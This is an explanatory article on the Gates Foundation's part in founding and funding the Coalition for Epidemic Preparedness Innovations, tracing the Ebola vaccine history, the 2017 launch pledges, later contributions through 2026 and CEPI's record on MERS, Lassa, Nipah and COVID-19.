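# The Gates Foundation's founding role in the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)

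## Why did the West African Ebola epidemic lead to a new vaccine fund?

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a non-profit association in Oslo that funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases for which the market is too small for vaccine companies. Its money comes from governments and foundations. Five founders launched it at Davos, Switzerland, in January 2017: the Gates Foundation, the Norwegian and Indian governments, the World Economic Forum and Wellcome. The Gates Foundation, then called the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, is Bill Gates's charity in Seattle. Wellcome is a British charity that funds health research. The World Economic Forum organises the yearly meeting of political and business leaders at Davos.

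CEPI's founders acted after the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through contact with the very sick and the dead, so it mostly struck people who nursed patients or handled bodies. The epidemic killed more than 11,300 people, as Kelland (2017) reported in *Global coalition aims to outpace epidemics with new vaccines*. More than 28,000 fell ill, according to *Lessons Learned from the Development and Roll-Out of the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP*, a review of the vaccine that came out of the crisis. Another review, *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases*, puts the economic and social burden at over $53 billion.

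No Ebola vaccine was licensed when the epidemic began, although a Canadian government laboratory had developed one more than ten years earlier, and it had completely protected monkeys.

### From laboratory to licence

Scientists first test a new vaccine in animals, usually mice and then, for a disease like Ebola, monkeys. If it protects them, a manufacturer has to produce it to the standard that regulators require for human use, and a regulator has to permit human trials, which have three phases. In phase 1, healthy volunteers, often a few dozen, receive the vaccine while researchers look mainly for harm. In phase 2, researchers measure the immune response and gather more evidence on safety in hundreds of people or more. Phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents illness in people at risk of the disease, often thousands of them. A regulator normally decides whether to license the vaccine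 only after phase 3, and until it is licensed it is called a "vaccine candidate".

Developing a vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Applying lessons from the Ebola vaccine experience*. In *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund*, Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar (2015) put the capital cost of one new vaccine, including the factory, at $500 million to $1 billion or more. They noted that only about 7% of projects that reach preclinical development lead to a licensed product.

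Vaccines for epidemic diseases are also difficult to test because phase 3 trials need people who are catching the disease, and between outbreaks almost nobody is. Until the next outbreak, a developer can usually do no more than finish phases 1 and 2 and store some frozen doses. In 2014, no Ebola vaccine had got that far. About 15 were in preclinical development, and one earlier candidate had entered phase 1 before its developers dropped it.

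### The vaccine that waited

The Canadian candidate vaccine, rVSV-ZEBOV, is a livestock virus that scientists altered to carry the surface protein of the Zaire species of Ebola virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the protein. *From discovery to delivery* (Herder, Graham and Gold, 2020) traces its history through more than 1,600 pages of internal government records. Heinz Feldmann came to the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg in 1999 and, within three years, had invented the vaccine with Steven Jones and Ute Ströher. Canada filed for a patent in 2002, but no company wanted the vaccine despite its excellent results in animals.

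So the laboratory continued alone. In 2006 it won money from a Canadian biosecurity programme that focused more on bioterrorism than on African outbreaks, and drew up a project with a budget of C$5.9 million. A German contractor, IDT Biologika, failed twice to make clinical-grade vaccine before delivering 1,350 doses in June 2013 for about C$877,000. When Guinea reported its first Ebola deaths nine months later, no one had yet received the vaccine in a trial.

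By then BioProtection Systems, a start-up in an Iowa research park, held the rights under a licence it had signed in May 2010. NewLink Genetics bought the start-up the following year. Neither company had ever won approval for a product. The licence required reasonable efforts and written progress reports, but Herder and colleagues found that the company filed no reports between 2010 and 2014. The company took a year and a half to arrange a meeting with the US Food and Drug Administration about a first human trial, and it left the last round of animal tests to the laboratory in Winnipeg.

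The epidemic ended the deadlock within months. Canada gave 800 vials of the vaccine to the World Health Organization (WHO). The first phase 1 trials opened in the United States in October 2014, and others followed in Europe, Kenya and Canada in November. Also in November, the drug company Merck took over the rights from NewLink, which received $50 million. Public bodies paid for the trials.

Lack of money only partly explains why the vaccine had not completed phase 1 trials before 2014. Making the doses cost less than a million Canadian dollars, so a competent developer with a modest grant could surely have completed the trials by then. But BioProtection Systems, the private licensee, received about $9.7 million from US government departments between 2008 and 2013, not necessarily all of it for this vaccine, and made little progress on Ebola. Herder and colleagues conclude that the company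 probably slowed the work down, and that public laboratories should look for other ways to develop their own inventions. On their account, a donor who only pays companies to develop vaccines addresses just part of the problem.

### The trial in Guinea

By the time the rVSV-ZEBOV vaccine was ready for phase 3, Ebola cases were falling, and hardly any of the thousands of people in an ordinary trial would have been exposed to the virus. The WHO-led trial team therefore recruited people around confirmed cases. Each time a laboratory confirmed a case, one group of staff listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, typically around 80 people. After the list was closed, a random draw decided whether this "ring" would get the vaccine immediately or 21 days later. *The ring vaccination trial*, the paper that set out the design, explains that there was no placebo because people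 in Guinea and abroad objected to leaving anyone at risk unprotected when a potentially effective vaccine was available.

The pilot phase began on 23 March 2015. Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) give the final results in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*. They compared 51 rings with immediate vaccination against 47 with delayed vaccination. To estimate efficacy, they counted only cases that began ten days or more after random assignment, because people who fell ill earlier may have been infected too soon for the vaccine to protect them. In the first ten days, the two arms had similar numbers of cases (20 and 21). After that, no one who had received immediate vaccination fell ill, while 16 eligible people in the delayed rings did.

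That gives an efficacy of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.9% to 100%. The interval is wide because there were only 16 cases. The result may also be biased, because about a third of eligible people in the immediate rings were never vaccinated, and people who accept a vaccine may differ from those who refuse or are away. Among everyone eligible, vaccinated or not, there were 7 cases in the immediate rings and 16 in the delayed rings. That is an effect of about 65%, which chance alone could explain. However, all 7 people infected in the immediate rings were unvaccinated. When the researchers compared vaccinated people only with those in the delayed rings who had consented on the first day, there were 0 cases against 10. The vaccine clearly works, but the trial could not measure its efficacy precisely.

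The Guinea trial also nearly had too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked, as the country had only 476 during the trial. Two other trials of the vaccine, in Liberia and Sierra Leone, started too late to find enough cases and could measure only safety and immune response, according to *Development of Pandemic Vaccines*. The vaccine was approved in November 2019, five years after the first volunteer was injected.

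WHO, Wellcome, the British government, Médecins Sans Frontières, the Norwegian foreign ministry and several Canadian agencies paid for the Guinea trial. The Gates Foundation is not listed among the funders. It had given WHO $5 million in 2014 for emergency operations and "R&D assessments", but its announcement of that grant does not mention a trial. Of CEPI's eventual founders, Wellcome and Norway were the ones with direct experience of funding a vaccine trial during the epidemic.

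### Why companies stayed away

The history of rVSV-ZEBOV before 2014 was typical of vaccines for this kind of disease. Outbreaks are rare and unpredictable, so a company may develop a vaccine that nobody ever orders. Outbreaks also tend to hit countries that cannot pay much. A company cannot count on recovering its costs by charging a high price during an emergency, because governments and aid agencies will demand that everyone in danger gets the vaccine. When CEPI launched, Joanne Liu, then head of Médecins Sans Frontières, insisted that new vaccines had to be "accessible and affordable for all communities in times of health crisis".

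Responding to an outbreak can also force a company to make less of its other products. Andrew Witty, chief executive of the British drugmaker GSK, said that there was "almost zero excess capacity in the global vaccine world" and that none of his production lines ever stood idle. Fierce Pharma's *Outbreak prep demands more vaccine capacity* reports his example of the Ebola outbreak, when GSK came close to cutting its output of rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against a deadly diarrhoea. That cut could have led to deaths elsewhere, as well as lost sales.

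Gates (2015), in *The Next Epidemic*, described the same problem from the funder's side. Companies face an opportunity cost when they move researchers from commercial projects to vaccines "for epidemics that may not happen". He called such work a kind of insurance policy and thought the world might need an international funding system that accounted for those costs. Witty also compared the work to insurance. He wanted more vaccines to have completed phase 2 before a pathogen appeared, and he offered a GSK facility that would work on them on a "no profit, no loss" basis for an estimated $40 million to $50 million a year, according to BusinessLIVE's *Drugmakers back vaccine development to contain outbreak emergencies* (2017). GSK stood to gain from a fund that paid its costs, but its offer is consistent with cost being the obstacle, since the company was willing to do the work if someone else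 paid.

### The Gates Foundation's own response

The foundation's main contribution during the epidemic was emergency money. On 10 September 2014 it committed $50 million, on top of more than $10 million already promised. Blankinship (2014), in *Gates Foundation to spend $50M on Ebola response*, called it the foundation's largest donation to a humanitarian effort. The earlier money included the $5 million for WHO and another $5 million for the US Fund for UNICEF, which went on medical supplies, coordination and health information in the three countries. A further $2 million was to go at once to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These details come from the release itself, *Gates Foundation Commits $50 Million to Support Emergency Response to Ebola* (2014), which also promised to speed up work on treatments, vaccines and diagnostics but named no vaccine grant. (In 2026 the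 Gates Foundation (2026) again opened with emergency funds, an initial $15 million, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda.)

The Gates Foundation (2014) announced on 18 November that it would put $5.7 million into trials of Ebola treatments in Guinea and other affected countries. It named Clinical Research Management, an American company, as the recipient. The company would collect blood plasma from Ebola survivors, whose antibodies might help the sick. The programme would also test drugs, including the antiviral brincidofovir.

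Gates acknowledged a few months later that the plasma work had gone badly. His staff had begun looking for equipment in early September and soon found partners who had it. But there was no clear process for approving a new treatment or for sending plasma abroad for processing and bringing it back. By the end of 2014, only a few patients in West Africa had received plasma, too few to tell whether it helped.

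Gates drew on this experience in his essay, a shorter version of which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the spring of 2015. He blamed no single institution and called the slow response "a global failure". Most of his proposals were for measures other than vaccines: better primary care and disease surveillance, trained reserves of staff, military transport, and a global body with the authority and budget to coordinate them. On vaccines, where he admitted to "a bias", he wanted enough research money for scientists to design a vaccine, test its safety and have it ready for mass production within a few months, a goal he thought might take a decade to reach. He also predicted that too few patients would be left to judge the Ebola vaccines by the time they reached their final trials, as happened in two of the three trials. The essay did not propose a dedicated vaccine fund.

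### A fund of two billion dollars

Stanley Plotkin, Adel Mahmoud and Jeremy Farrar made that proposal in the same journal in July 2015. Plotkin and Mahmoud were vaccine specialists at American universities, and Farrar was the director of Wellcome. They asked for at least $2 billion to start with, half from governments and half from foundations and industry.

The proposed fund would support vaccines through the so-called "valley of death", the stage after good animal results when a candidate needs clinical-grade manufacture, a phase 1 trial and some proof that it produces a protective immune response. University laboratories and small biotechnology firms could not afford those steps, and only four large manufacturers still focused on vaccines. The fund would take candidates through phase 2 and pay for a small stockpile, leaving phase 3 to a drug company, probably with government help. An independent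 panel would judge competing proposals, and grantees would have to meet milestones to keep their money. That rule might have revealed BioProtection Systems' lack of progress fairly early. Donors would hold most of the votes on the board.

They noted that the Ebola emergency had already cost an estimated $8 billion. They argued that if a fund had put even one candidate vaccine through human safety and immune-response tests before 2014, health workers could have begun vaccinating at the start of the epidemic, "potentially saving thousands of lives".

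The case for having a tested candidate and a small stockpile ready seems sound, even if nobody can say how many deaths it would have prevented. A vaccine that had only completed phase 2 would still have been unproven, and someone would have had to authorise its use. The 1,350 doses from Germany would have been too few once the virus reached the cities. But ring vaccination needs few doses early on, when an outbreak consists of a few chains of infection; the entire Guinea trial vaccinated 5,837 people. The sum is easier to doubt, because *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* later estimated that taking vaccines for epidemic infectious diseases only as far as early phase 2 would cost at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

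Official inquiries into the epidemic also called for a new system to stimulate the development of epidemic vaccines. At its launch, CEPI (2017) described itself as "a direct response" to four expert reports that had made this call. CEPI's *New vaccines for a safer world* (2016) lists their sources: WHO's Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, an independent panel of Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, the US National Academy of Medicine, and a high-level panel that the UN Secretary-General had set up in April 2015. The UN panel's remit was much wider than vaccines, covering how national and international systems prevent and respond to health crises.

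The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Pledges $100 Million to Prevent Epidemics* (2017) traces the idea to the journal article that Farrar co-wrote and a discussion that Bill Gates led at a G7 meeting in Berlin in 2015.

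## How was CEPI founded, and what did the Gates Foundation do and pledge?

CEPI took a year to set up, from the Davos meeting in January 2016 to the next in January 2017, but the discussions behind it began earlier. In March 2015 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor and chair of the G7, convened a meeting of experts in Berlin, which Bill Gates chaired. The concept note that the Norwegian government published in October 2016 dates the start of the discussions to that meeting. Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)* that accounts differ on when the discussions began and agree only that the idea gained real momentum in October 2015, at a meeting that WHO hosted in Oslo.

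### From Davos to Davos

On 21 January 2016, representatives of governments, drug companies, research funders and charities agreed at Davos to look for new ways of developing vaccines against epidemic threats. According to *New vaccines against epidemic* (2017), a commentary that CEPI's organisers published at the launch, the meeting was a response to the 2015 call for a vaccine fund and to proposals from large vaccine manufacturers, which were interested in new partnerships dedicated to this work.

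Three teams of experts then met between February and June to settle what the new body should do, according to CIDRAP News' *New $460 million effort takes aim at MERS, Lassa, Nipah*. One team covered science and regulation, another partnerships with companies, and the third finance. The teams gathered in Oslo on 6 and 7 April, and a leadership group met in Washington on 17 May, according to *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations*, Kristensen's (2016) slide presentation to manufacturers from developing countries. The teams recommended that CEPI fund vaccine candidates from the last animal studies through phase 2, with small stockpiles. Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar had proposed almost the same scope a year earlier.

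In June, John-Arne Røttingen of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health became interim chief executive. The five founders set CEPI up as a legal body in August, according to *CEPI Call for Proposals*, a notice from FEMS, a federation of European microbiology societies. The interim board first met in London on 31 August. The concept note followed in October, along with a draft of CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016), whose cover is dated November.

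CEPI announced its launch on 18 January 2017. Gates spoke alongside Farrar and Alpha Condé, the president of Guinea, at the public session in Davos the following afternoon, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEPI* (2017). Both dates therefore appear in accounts of the founding.

### What each founder supplied

Norway did most of the practical work of setting up CEPI. Its public health institute housed the interim secretariat, and Røttingen came from the institute's staff. The institute also buys all the vaccines for Norway's health system, which made it an awkward host for an organisation that would work closely with vaccine manufacturers. The founders therefore made CEPI a separate association under Norwegian law, partly to protect the institute's independence and partly to protect CEPI from the institute.

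India supplied the interim chair, K. VijayRaghavan, the top official in its Department of Biotechnology. He and Andrew Witty of GSK also led the partnerships team. In Wellcome's *Global partnership launched to prevent epidemics with new vaccines*, he said India's vaccine companies had made vaccines more widely available around the world. The World Economic Forum brought the parties together, at Davos and elsewhere. Wellcome contributed its director, Farrar, and a large staff team. It also made a grant towards the secretariat's operations, recorded in 360Giving's *Supporting various operational activities of the CEPI secretariat*.

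An annex to the business plan lists the people involved and is the best evidence of what the Gates Foundation did apart from giving money. The "core group" of founding partners had 26 members. Nine represented the Norwegian government, eight came from Wellcome, four from the Gates Foundation, four from the World Economic Forum and one from an Indian medical college. The foundation's four were Samia Saad, Sindura Ganapathi, Penny Heaton and Anja Langenbucher. Heaton also sat on the 33-member science team, and her colleague Nick O'Donohoe sat on the 13-member finance team. Nobody from the foundation sat on the partnerships team or was among the seven people who chaired the three teams.

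Trevor Mundel, the president of the foundation's global health division, was its most senior representative. He belonged to the 17-member leadership group and later joined the interim board. In a statement for the business plan, he wrote that the foundation was working with public and private partners to "overcome market failures" and speed up vaccine development. He added that CEPI would need to be accompanied by a better system for detecting outbreaks.

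The participant lists suggest that the foundation was a working partner throughout the planning, but with a smaller team than Norway or Wellcome. Gates himself is not on any of them. The lists do not show how much each person contributed, and the plan does not record who wrote which part, how much time the foundation's staff gave, or whether the foundation paid for any of the preparatory work in 2016.

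### The pledges

At the launch, CEPI announced $460 million towards the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years. It named five sources:

| Funder | Pledge | Period | Share of $460m | Founder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $125m | five years | 27% | no |
| Norway | about $120m | five years | 26% | yes |
| Gates Foundation | $100m | five years | 22% | yes |
| Wellcome | $100m | five years | 22% | yes |
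| Germany | $10.6m | 2017 only | 2% | no |

The pledges in the table add up to about $456 million, so the announced total of $460 million was rounded. Exchange rates also shifted the sums a little. Norway pledged one billion kroner, and the Norwegian government's *Norway to provide US$115m to develop new vaccines against pandemics* gives a slightly lower dollar value. Germany planned to add more in later years. Eurasia Review's *Initiative Aims To Prepare Vaccines To Speed Up Global Response To Epidemics* mentions promises of $700 million in all, but the launch release itemises only the $460 million.

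The Gates Foundation pledged as much as Wellcome and less than either Japan or Norway. Its pledge was about 22% of the money announced, and would be 10% of CEPI's funding if CEPI reached its target. CEPI planned to cap the share of its funding that any one body could provide, so that no single donor could steer its strategy, but its business plan did not set a percentage.

The launch release lists no conditions on the foundation's $100 million. Any conditions would normally be in the grant agreement, and the foundation's online grant records are too brief to show them. The record of a later grant, the Gates Foundation's *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations* (2020), says in one line that the money was for developing vaccines against emerging diseases "for populations in need". The foundation used the same wording for another grant in 2022.

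### Founders and first funders

Three of CEPI's five founders were also among its first five funders. The other two funders were Germany and Japan. The other two founders were India, which was still deciding how much to give, and the World Economic Forum, which made no pledge at the launch.

Even official sources have confused CEPI's founders with the contributors to its $460 million in funding. The European Commission's *Grant to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)* counts Germany and Japan among the founders and omits the World Economic Forum. A 2022 Wellcome release also includes Germany and Japan among the parties that launched CEPI. Conversely, the Norwegian government's launch statement wrongly lists India, a founder, as a contributor. The business plan settles who founded the legal association, since it lists India and the World Economic Forum as founders but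 not Germany or Japan.

### What the money was for

CEPI first aimed to develop two vaccine candidates against each of three viruses (MERS, Lassa and Nipah) before any of them caused a large epidemic. MERS is a coronavirus that probably reaches people from camels, and by January 2017 it had killed 666 of the 1,879 people known to have caught it. Lassa fever, which rodents spread, infects an estimated 100,000 to 300,000 people a year in West Africa and kills about 5,000. Nipah, which fruit bats carry, often inflames the brain and kills about 40% of those who fall ill. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that CEPI chose the three based on WHO's assessments of how likely an outbreak was, how dangerous it would be and how feasible a vaccine was. CEPI also planned to look into vaccines against Zika and against several strains of Ebola and its relative Marburg.

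Six candidates was an ambitious goal, at the upper end of the business plan's target of bringing four to six candidates through phase 2 by 2021 at a cost of $600 million to $1 billion. According to the plan, CEPI could do this by backing seven to nine candidates, some of them already in human trials. But Lassa and Nipah had no confirmed candidate in human trials at the time. In the plan's cost model, 57% of candidates succeed in the late preclinical stage, 72% in phase 1 and 79% in phase 2, so a candidate that starts with animal studies has about a 32% chance of completing phase 2. CEPI would therefore have to start about twelve candidates to end up with two each for Lassa and Nipah, before spending anything on MERS. Three Lassa candidates had fully protected monkeys, which was encouraging, but the Canadian Ebola vaccine had also done so a decade before it reached a patient.

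The second aim was to respond faster to viruses that nobody had foreseen. CEPI wanted to invest in vaccine "platforms", technologies that stay largely the same from one vaccine to the next while developers swap in the part that matches the new virus. In an interview at Davos for Scientific American's *Rapid-Response Vaccines for Epidemic Outbreaks* (2017), Mundel said the foundation cared about this because the next outbreak would probably come from a virus on nobody's list, as Zika had, and a vaccine against the wrong virus, or even the wrong strain, would be useless. Using a new platform to make a vaccine against a known virus would produce both a possible vaccine and a tested platform for the same money, which he called "kind of a two for one".

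The platforms that excited Mundel most used RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. An RNA vaccine gives muscle cells the instructions for a viral protein, and the cells then make it, so a small dose is enough. To make a vaccine against another virus, developers would change only the sequence of the RNA. Mundel hoped that developers could do most of the toxicology and manufacturing work once, and that regulators would then accept a much shorter set of tests for each new vaccine. He admitted that this was unproven. The body destroys unmodified RNA within minutes, and a vaccine must also evade cells' defences against foreign RNA.

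Before CEPI awarded its first grant, the foundation had invested in two rival companies working on RNA, CureVac in Germany and Moderna in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The foundation was therefore not a disinterested judge of platforms, though that does not make its argument for them wrong.

### What Gates hoped for

At the Davos session, Gates returned to the economic problem he had described in 2015 and said that governments had to create the right incentives. He also called epidemics the most likely cause of, "say, 10 million excess deaths" (Solomon 2017, *Bill Gates Is Helping to Launch a Global Coalition to ‘Outsmart Epidemics’*).

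Gates also put more weight on platforms than CEPI's launch release did, which covered known viruses first and unknown ones afterwards. He told Bloomberg that "our goal is really platform development", in an interview that AmCham Norway's *Gates Foundation, MSD and Norway Spearhead New Initiative* reprints. A month later, in the speech published as the Gates Foundation's *Munich Security Conference* (2017), he said that sharply cutting deaths from a fast-moving airborne disease would require developing and licensing a vaccine in 90 days or less, instead of up to ten years. He presented CEPI as an important step toward that target.

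Mundel had shown the Davos audience a simulation of how many lives a faster vaccine could save. It assumed an influenza epidemic like that of 1918, which would kill 30 million people without a vaccine. An effective vaccine would save 2 million of them if it arrived after 30 weeks, 17 million after 22 weeks, and almost everyone after six weeks. A vaccine that arrives after the peak saves fewer people because most have already been exposed. The figures depend on how contagious the virus is and how quickly people get their doses, assumptions that Mundel did not give in the interview. He thought six weeks was almost inconceivable and three months perhaps possible. The record at the time was about six months, for an influenza vaccine that a company had made from the virus's genetic sequence alone.

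### Was CEPI Gates's creation?

Much of the coverage in 2017 put Gates or his foundation first. Business Insider's *Bill Gates is teaming up with world leaders* (2017) reported that the foundation had launched the coalition in partnership with world leaders. *New Global Coalition Aims to Stop Future Epidemics with New Vaccines* (Keet, 2017) credits the coalition's creation to the foundation "and other global partners", which is accurate but doesn't name the other four founders. An academic review, *Vaccines as Epidemic Insurance*, describes the launch as an announcement by Gates that his foundation, Wellcome, Norway and Germany would provide several hundred million dollars. It omits Japan, the largest funder, and India.

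The Gates Foundation was a co-founder of CEPI rather than its creator. Gates was the most famous person on the stage, which probably explains much of the credit he gets. He also has a real claim to a large share of it, because he chaired the earliest meeting in CEPI's own chronology, his foundation helped to found the legal association, and its staff worked on the plans. But others did at least as much. Norway ran the organisation in its first year, and Wellcome matched the foundation's money and had twice as many people in the core group. Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, who had published the proposal for a vaccine fund, all sat in the leadership group, and Plotkin co-led the science team.

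It is harder to establish who first had the idea. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits both the Berlin discussion and the journal article, which came four months later. According to the business plan, the experts in Berlin outlined a research and development agenda, but the plan does not record whether Gates or anyone else suggested a dedicated vaccine fund. The essay on epidemics that Gates published that same spring does not suggest one.

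## How much has the Gates Foundation given CEPI, and what has the shared fund achieved?

By April 2026 the Gates Foundation had contributed $275.28 million to CEPI, about 6.4% of the $4.33 billion CEPI had raised since its launch. These figures come from CEPI's Investors Overview of 29 April 2026, which counts a pledge as a contribution once it has become a signed agreement. CEPI calls its donors "investors", although they get no financial return.

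### The foundation's contributions

CEPI raises money in five-year periods. The foundation contributed $120 million in the first, CEPI 1.0 (2017–2021), made up of the $100 million it had pledged at Davos and $20 million for COVID-19 vaccines. It contributed $155.28 million in the second, CEPI 2.0 (2022–2026).

Most of the later money dates from January 2022, when the foundation and Wellcome each pledged $150 million. They announced the pledges in the week of CEPI's fifth anniversary, two months before a fundraising conference, and called on governments to follow. In Wellcome's release, Bill Gates argued that funding research early saves lives and prevents the worst outcomes. Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* reports that the two foundations were the first to announce pledges. Japan then promised $300 million and Britain £160 million ($211 million). With $236 million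 left over from its COVID-19 work, CEPI had more than $1 billion before the conference opened. But it had asked for $3.5 billion and ended up with only about $1.5 billion, so the foundations' example did not bring in as much government money as they wanted.

The overview also includes $3.88 million from Gates Philanthropy Partners, a separate charity that collects donations from others for causes the foundation supports.

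| Investor | Total contributed | Share of all money | Founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $775.91m | 17.9% | no |
| United Kingdom | $573.62m | 13.3% | no |
| Norway | $573.34m | 13.2% | yes |
| Wellcome | $280.91m | 6.5% | yes |
| Gates Foundation | $275.28m | 6.4% | yes |

Governments supplied about 86% of CEPI's money, and the two foundations gave almost all the rest. Germany, which pledged only $10.6 million at the launch, has since given nearly three times as much as the Gates Foundation.

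The Gates Foundation supplied about 12.7% of CEPI's core funding in CEPI 1.0 and 9.1% in CEPI 2.0. Its core contribution rose by more than half, but its share fell because other donors increased their contributions faster. Core funding excludes the COVID-19 vaccine programme, for which the foundation supplied about 1% of the money.

India, one of the five founders, does not appear in the overview. Its Department of Biotechnology instead set up Ind-CEPI, a domestic programme with a budget of about 3.1 billion rupees (roughly $45 million), to develop vaccines in India in line with CEPI's aims. CEPI also funds work in India, and in September 2026 it promised up to $8.9 million to Immunoscript, a company in Pune, for an RNA vaccine that needs no freezer, according to CEPI's *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* (2026).

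### The appeal for 2027–2031

CEPI estimates that its next five years, CEPI 3.0, will cost $3.6 billion. When it launched its appeal in February 2026, it had $1.1 billion and was seeking the other $2.5 billion. It wants the money to address health threats, including risks that AI could enable, according to Ravelo (2026) in *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*.

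Several donors have since pledged support. In May, CEPI (2026) announced commitments from the European Union and Singapore. In September, CEPI (2026) announced $240 million from Norway and Britain, along with a promise of continued support from Ethiopia. Norway pledged one billion kroner, the same amount it pledged at the launch, but that sum is now worth less after nearly ten years of inflation and a fall in the krone. Britain pledged up to £100 million, compared with £160 million in 2022.

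The April overview lists no Gates Foundation pledge for CEPI 3.0, and none had become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the foundation is pulling back, because it made its most recent pledge in the first month of CEPI 2.0, and CEPI 3.0 doesn't begin until January 2027.

### Why nobody can match a donor to a vaccine

CEPI pays for most of its work from a common fund. The foundation's money is mixed there with money from other donors, such as Germany, so nobody can say which vaccine it helped fund.

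Without the foundation's money, CEPI would probably have dropped some core projects and kept others, rather than cutting each by 9%, and there is no way of knowing which. Assigning the foundation its average share of every core project is therefore only bookkeeping. In June 2026, for example, CEPI promised up to $50 million to the American company Moderna, and the foundation's 9.1% share of that would be up to about $4.6 million.

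Donors can also earmark money for a particular programme, which makes it easier to follow. CEPI's programme for vaccines against Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola that broke out in 2026, has funding from the European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea, Italy and the Fund for Science and Technology, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The Gates Foundation is not on that list, but the programme also draws on CEPI's core funding, to which the foundation contributes. The foundation therefore deserves some of the credit for what CEPI achieves and some of the blame for what it fails to do, but only in proportion to its fairly small share of the funding.

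### MERS, Lassa and Nipah

CEPI missed its first target, which was to take four to six vaccine candidates through phase 2 by the end of 2021, starting with MERS, Lassa and Nipah. No candidate against any of those three diseases had completed phase 2 by then.

CEPI funded vaccine candidates for MERS, Lassa and Nipah that reached phase 2 trials, but none of these three had reached phase 3 by the end of 2025. The MERS candidate, from the American company Inovio, entered phase 2 in 2021, but its development later stopped. The first phase 2 trial of a Lassa vaccine began in Nigeria in 2024. IAVI, a non-profit developer in New York, had made the vaccine from the same livestock virus as the Canadian Ebola vaccine. The first phase 2 trial of a Nipah vaccine, from the University of Oxford, began in Bangladesh in December 2025.

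The pandemic explains some of the delay, because from 2020 it took up CEPI's staff time, developers' laboratories and much of the world's capacity to run trials. But the target was too optimistic from the start, given the failure rates in CEPI's own cost model.

CEPI did better with chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease that it later added to its list. It helped fund a vaccine from the French company Valneva, which American regulators licensed in November 2023. They suspended the licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects, some in older people.

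CEPI prefers broader measures of its work, such as its count of more than 50 vaccine candidates and 25 investments in platforms. These figures reflect how much work CEPI has started, but not how many candidates would be ready to use in an outbreak. In 2025, CEPI revised the results framework it uses to judge its work, partly because of recommendations from a mid-term review (CEPI, 2026).

### COVID-19

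CEPI's second aim at the launch was to respond quickly to unforeseen viruses, and it has achieved much more on this aim than on its first. It announced its first COVID-19 grants on 23 January 2020, when official counts were well under a thousand cases. Moderna, one of the three recipients, used the money to make doses for its first COVID-19 vaccine trial.

A few months later, CEPI made its largest commitments, promising up to $388 million to the American company Novavax and up to $384 million for the vaccine from Oxford and AstraZeneca. Much of this paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. An ordinary investor would avoid that risk, since the doses are worthless if the trial fails, but waiting for the result would have delayed the doses by months.

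Britain authorised the Oxford vaccine on 30 December 2020, and AstraZeneca says that it and its partners supplied more than three billion doses. Novavax won its first authorisation about ten months later, when most of the world's early demand had gone to other vaccines. The Oxford vaccine has since left the market for commercial reasons, according to BioSpace's *Moderna partners with CEPI on Ebola vaccine efforts amid outbreak in Africa*.

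CEPI's earlier work contributed to this success. The Oxford vaccine uses ChAdOx1, a chimpanzee cold virus that scientists altered so that it cannot multiply and carries the gene for a protein from the target virus. CEPI had been paying Oxford since 2018 to use ChAdOx1 against Lassa, Nipah and MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. This was the "two for one" that Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation had hoped for in 2017, although he had been more excited about RNA.

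In 2021, Samuel Cross and colleagues used publications and freedom-of-information requests to trace the funding of research on ChAdOx1, the technology behind Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine. CEPI provided 17.5% of the funding that Oxford disclosed for the years before 2020, making it the third-largest source after the European Commission and Wellcome. From January 2020, the British government provided more than 95% of the research money the team could identify, while CEPI helped pay for manufacturing.

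CEPI also led COVAX, a scheme to supply poorer countries with COVID-19 vaccines, alongside WHO and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for those countries. CEPI says that COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses and averted millions of deaths. This is plausible given an independent model by Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London, who estimated in 2022 that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, including 7.4 million in countries eligible for donor-funded COVAX doses. COVAX did not prevent all 7.4 million, because some of these countries, above all India, relied largely on doses they made or bought themselves.

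The same study estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if COVAX had met its goal of vaccinating at least 20% of people in every participating country by the end of 2021. COVAX did not ship its billionth dose until January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought up the early supply and India had stopped exports. Funding faster vaccine development did not give CEPI the power to make governments share doses.

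### An Ebola epidemic without a vaccine

The 2026 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is CEPI's hardest test so far, because it is so similar to the epidemic that led to CEPI's creation. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, one of four Ebola species known to be dangerous to people. When the authorities declared the outbreak on 15 May, no vaccine against the species was licensed, and no candidate had begun human trials.

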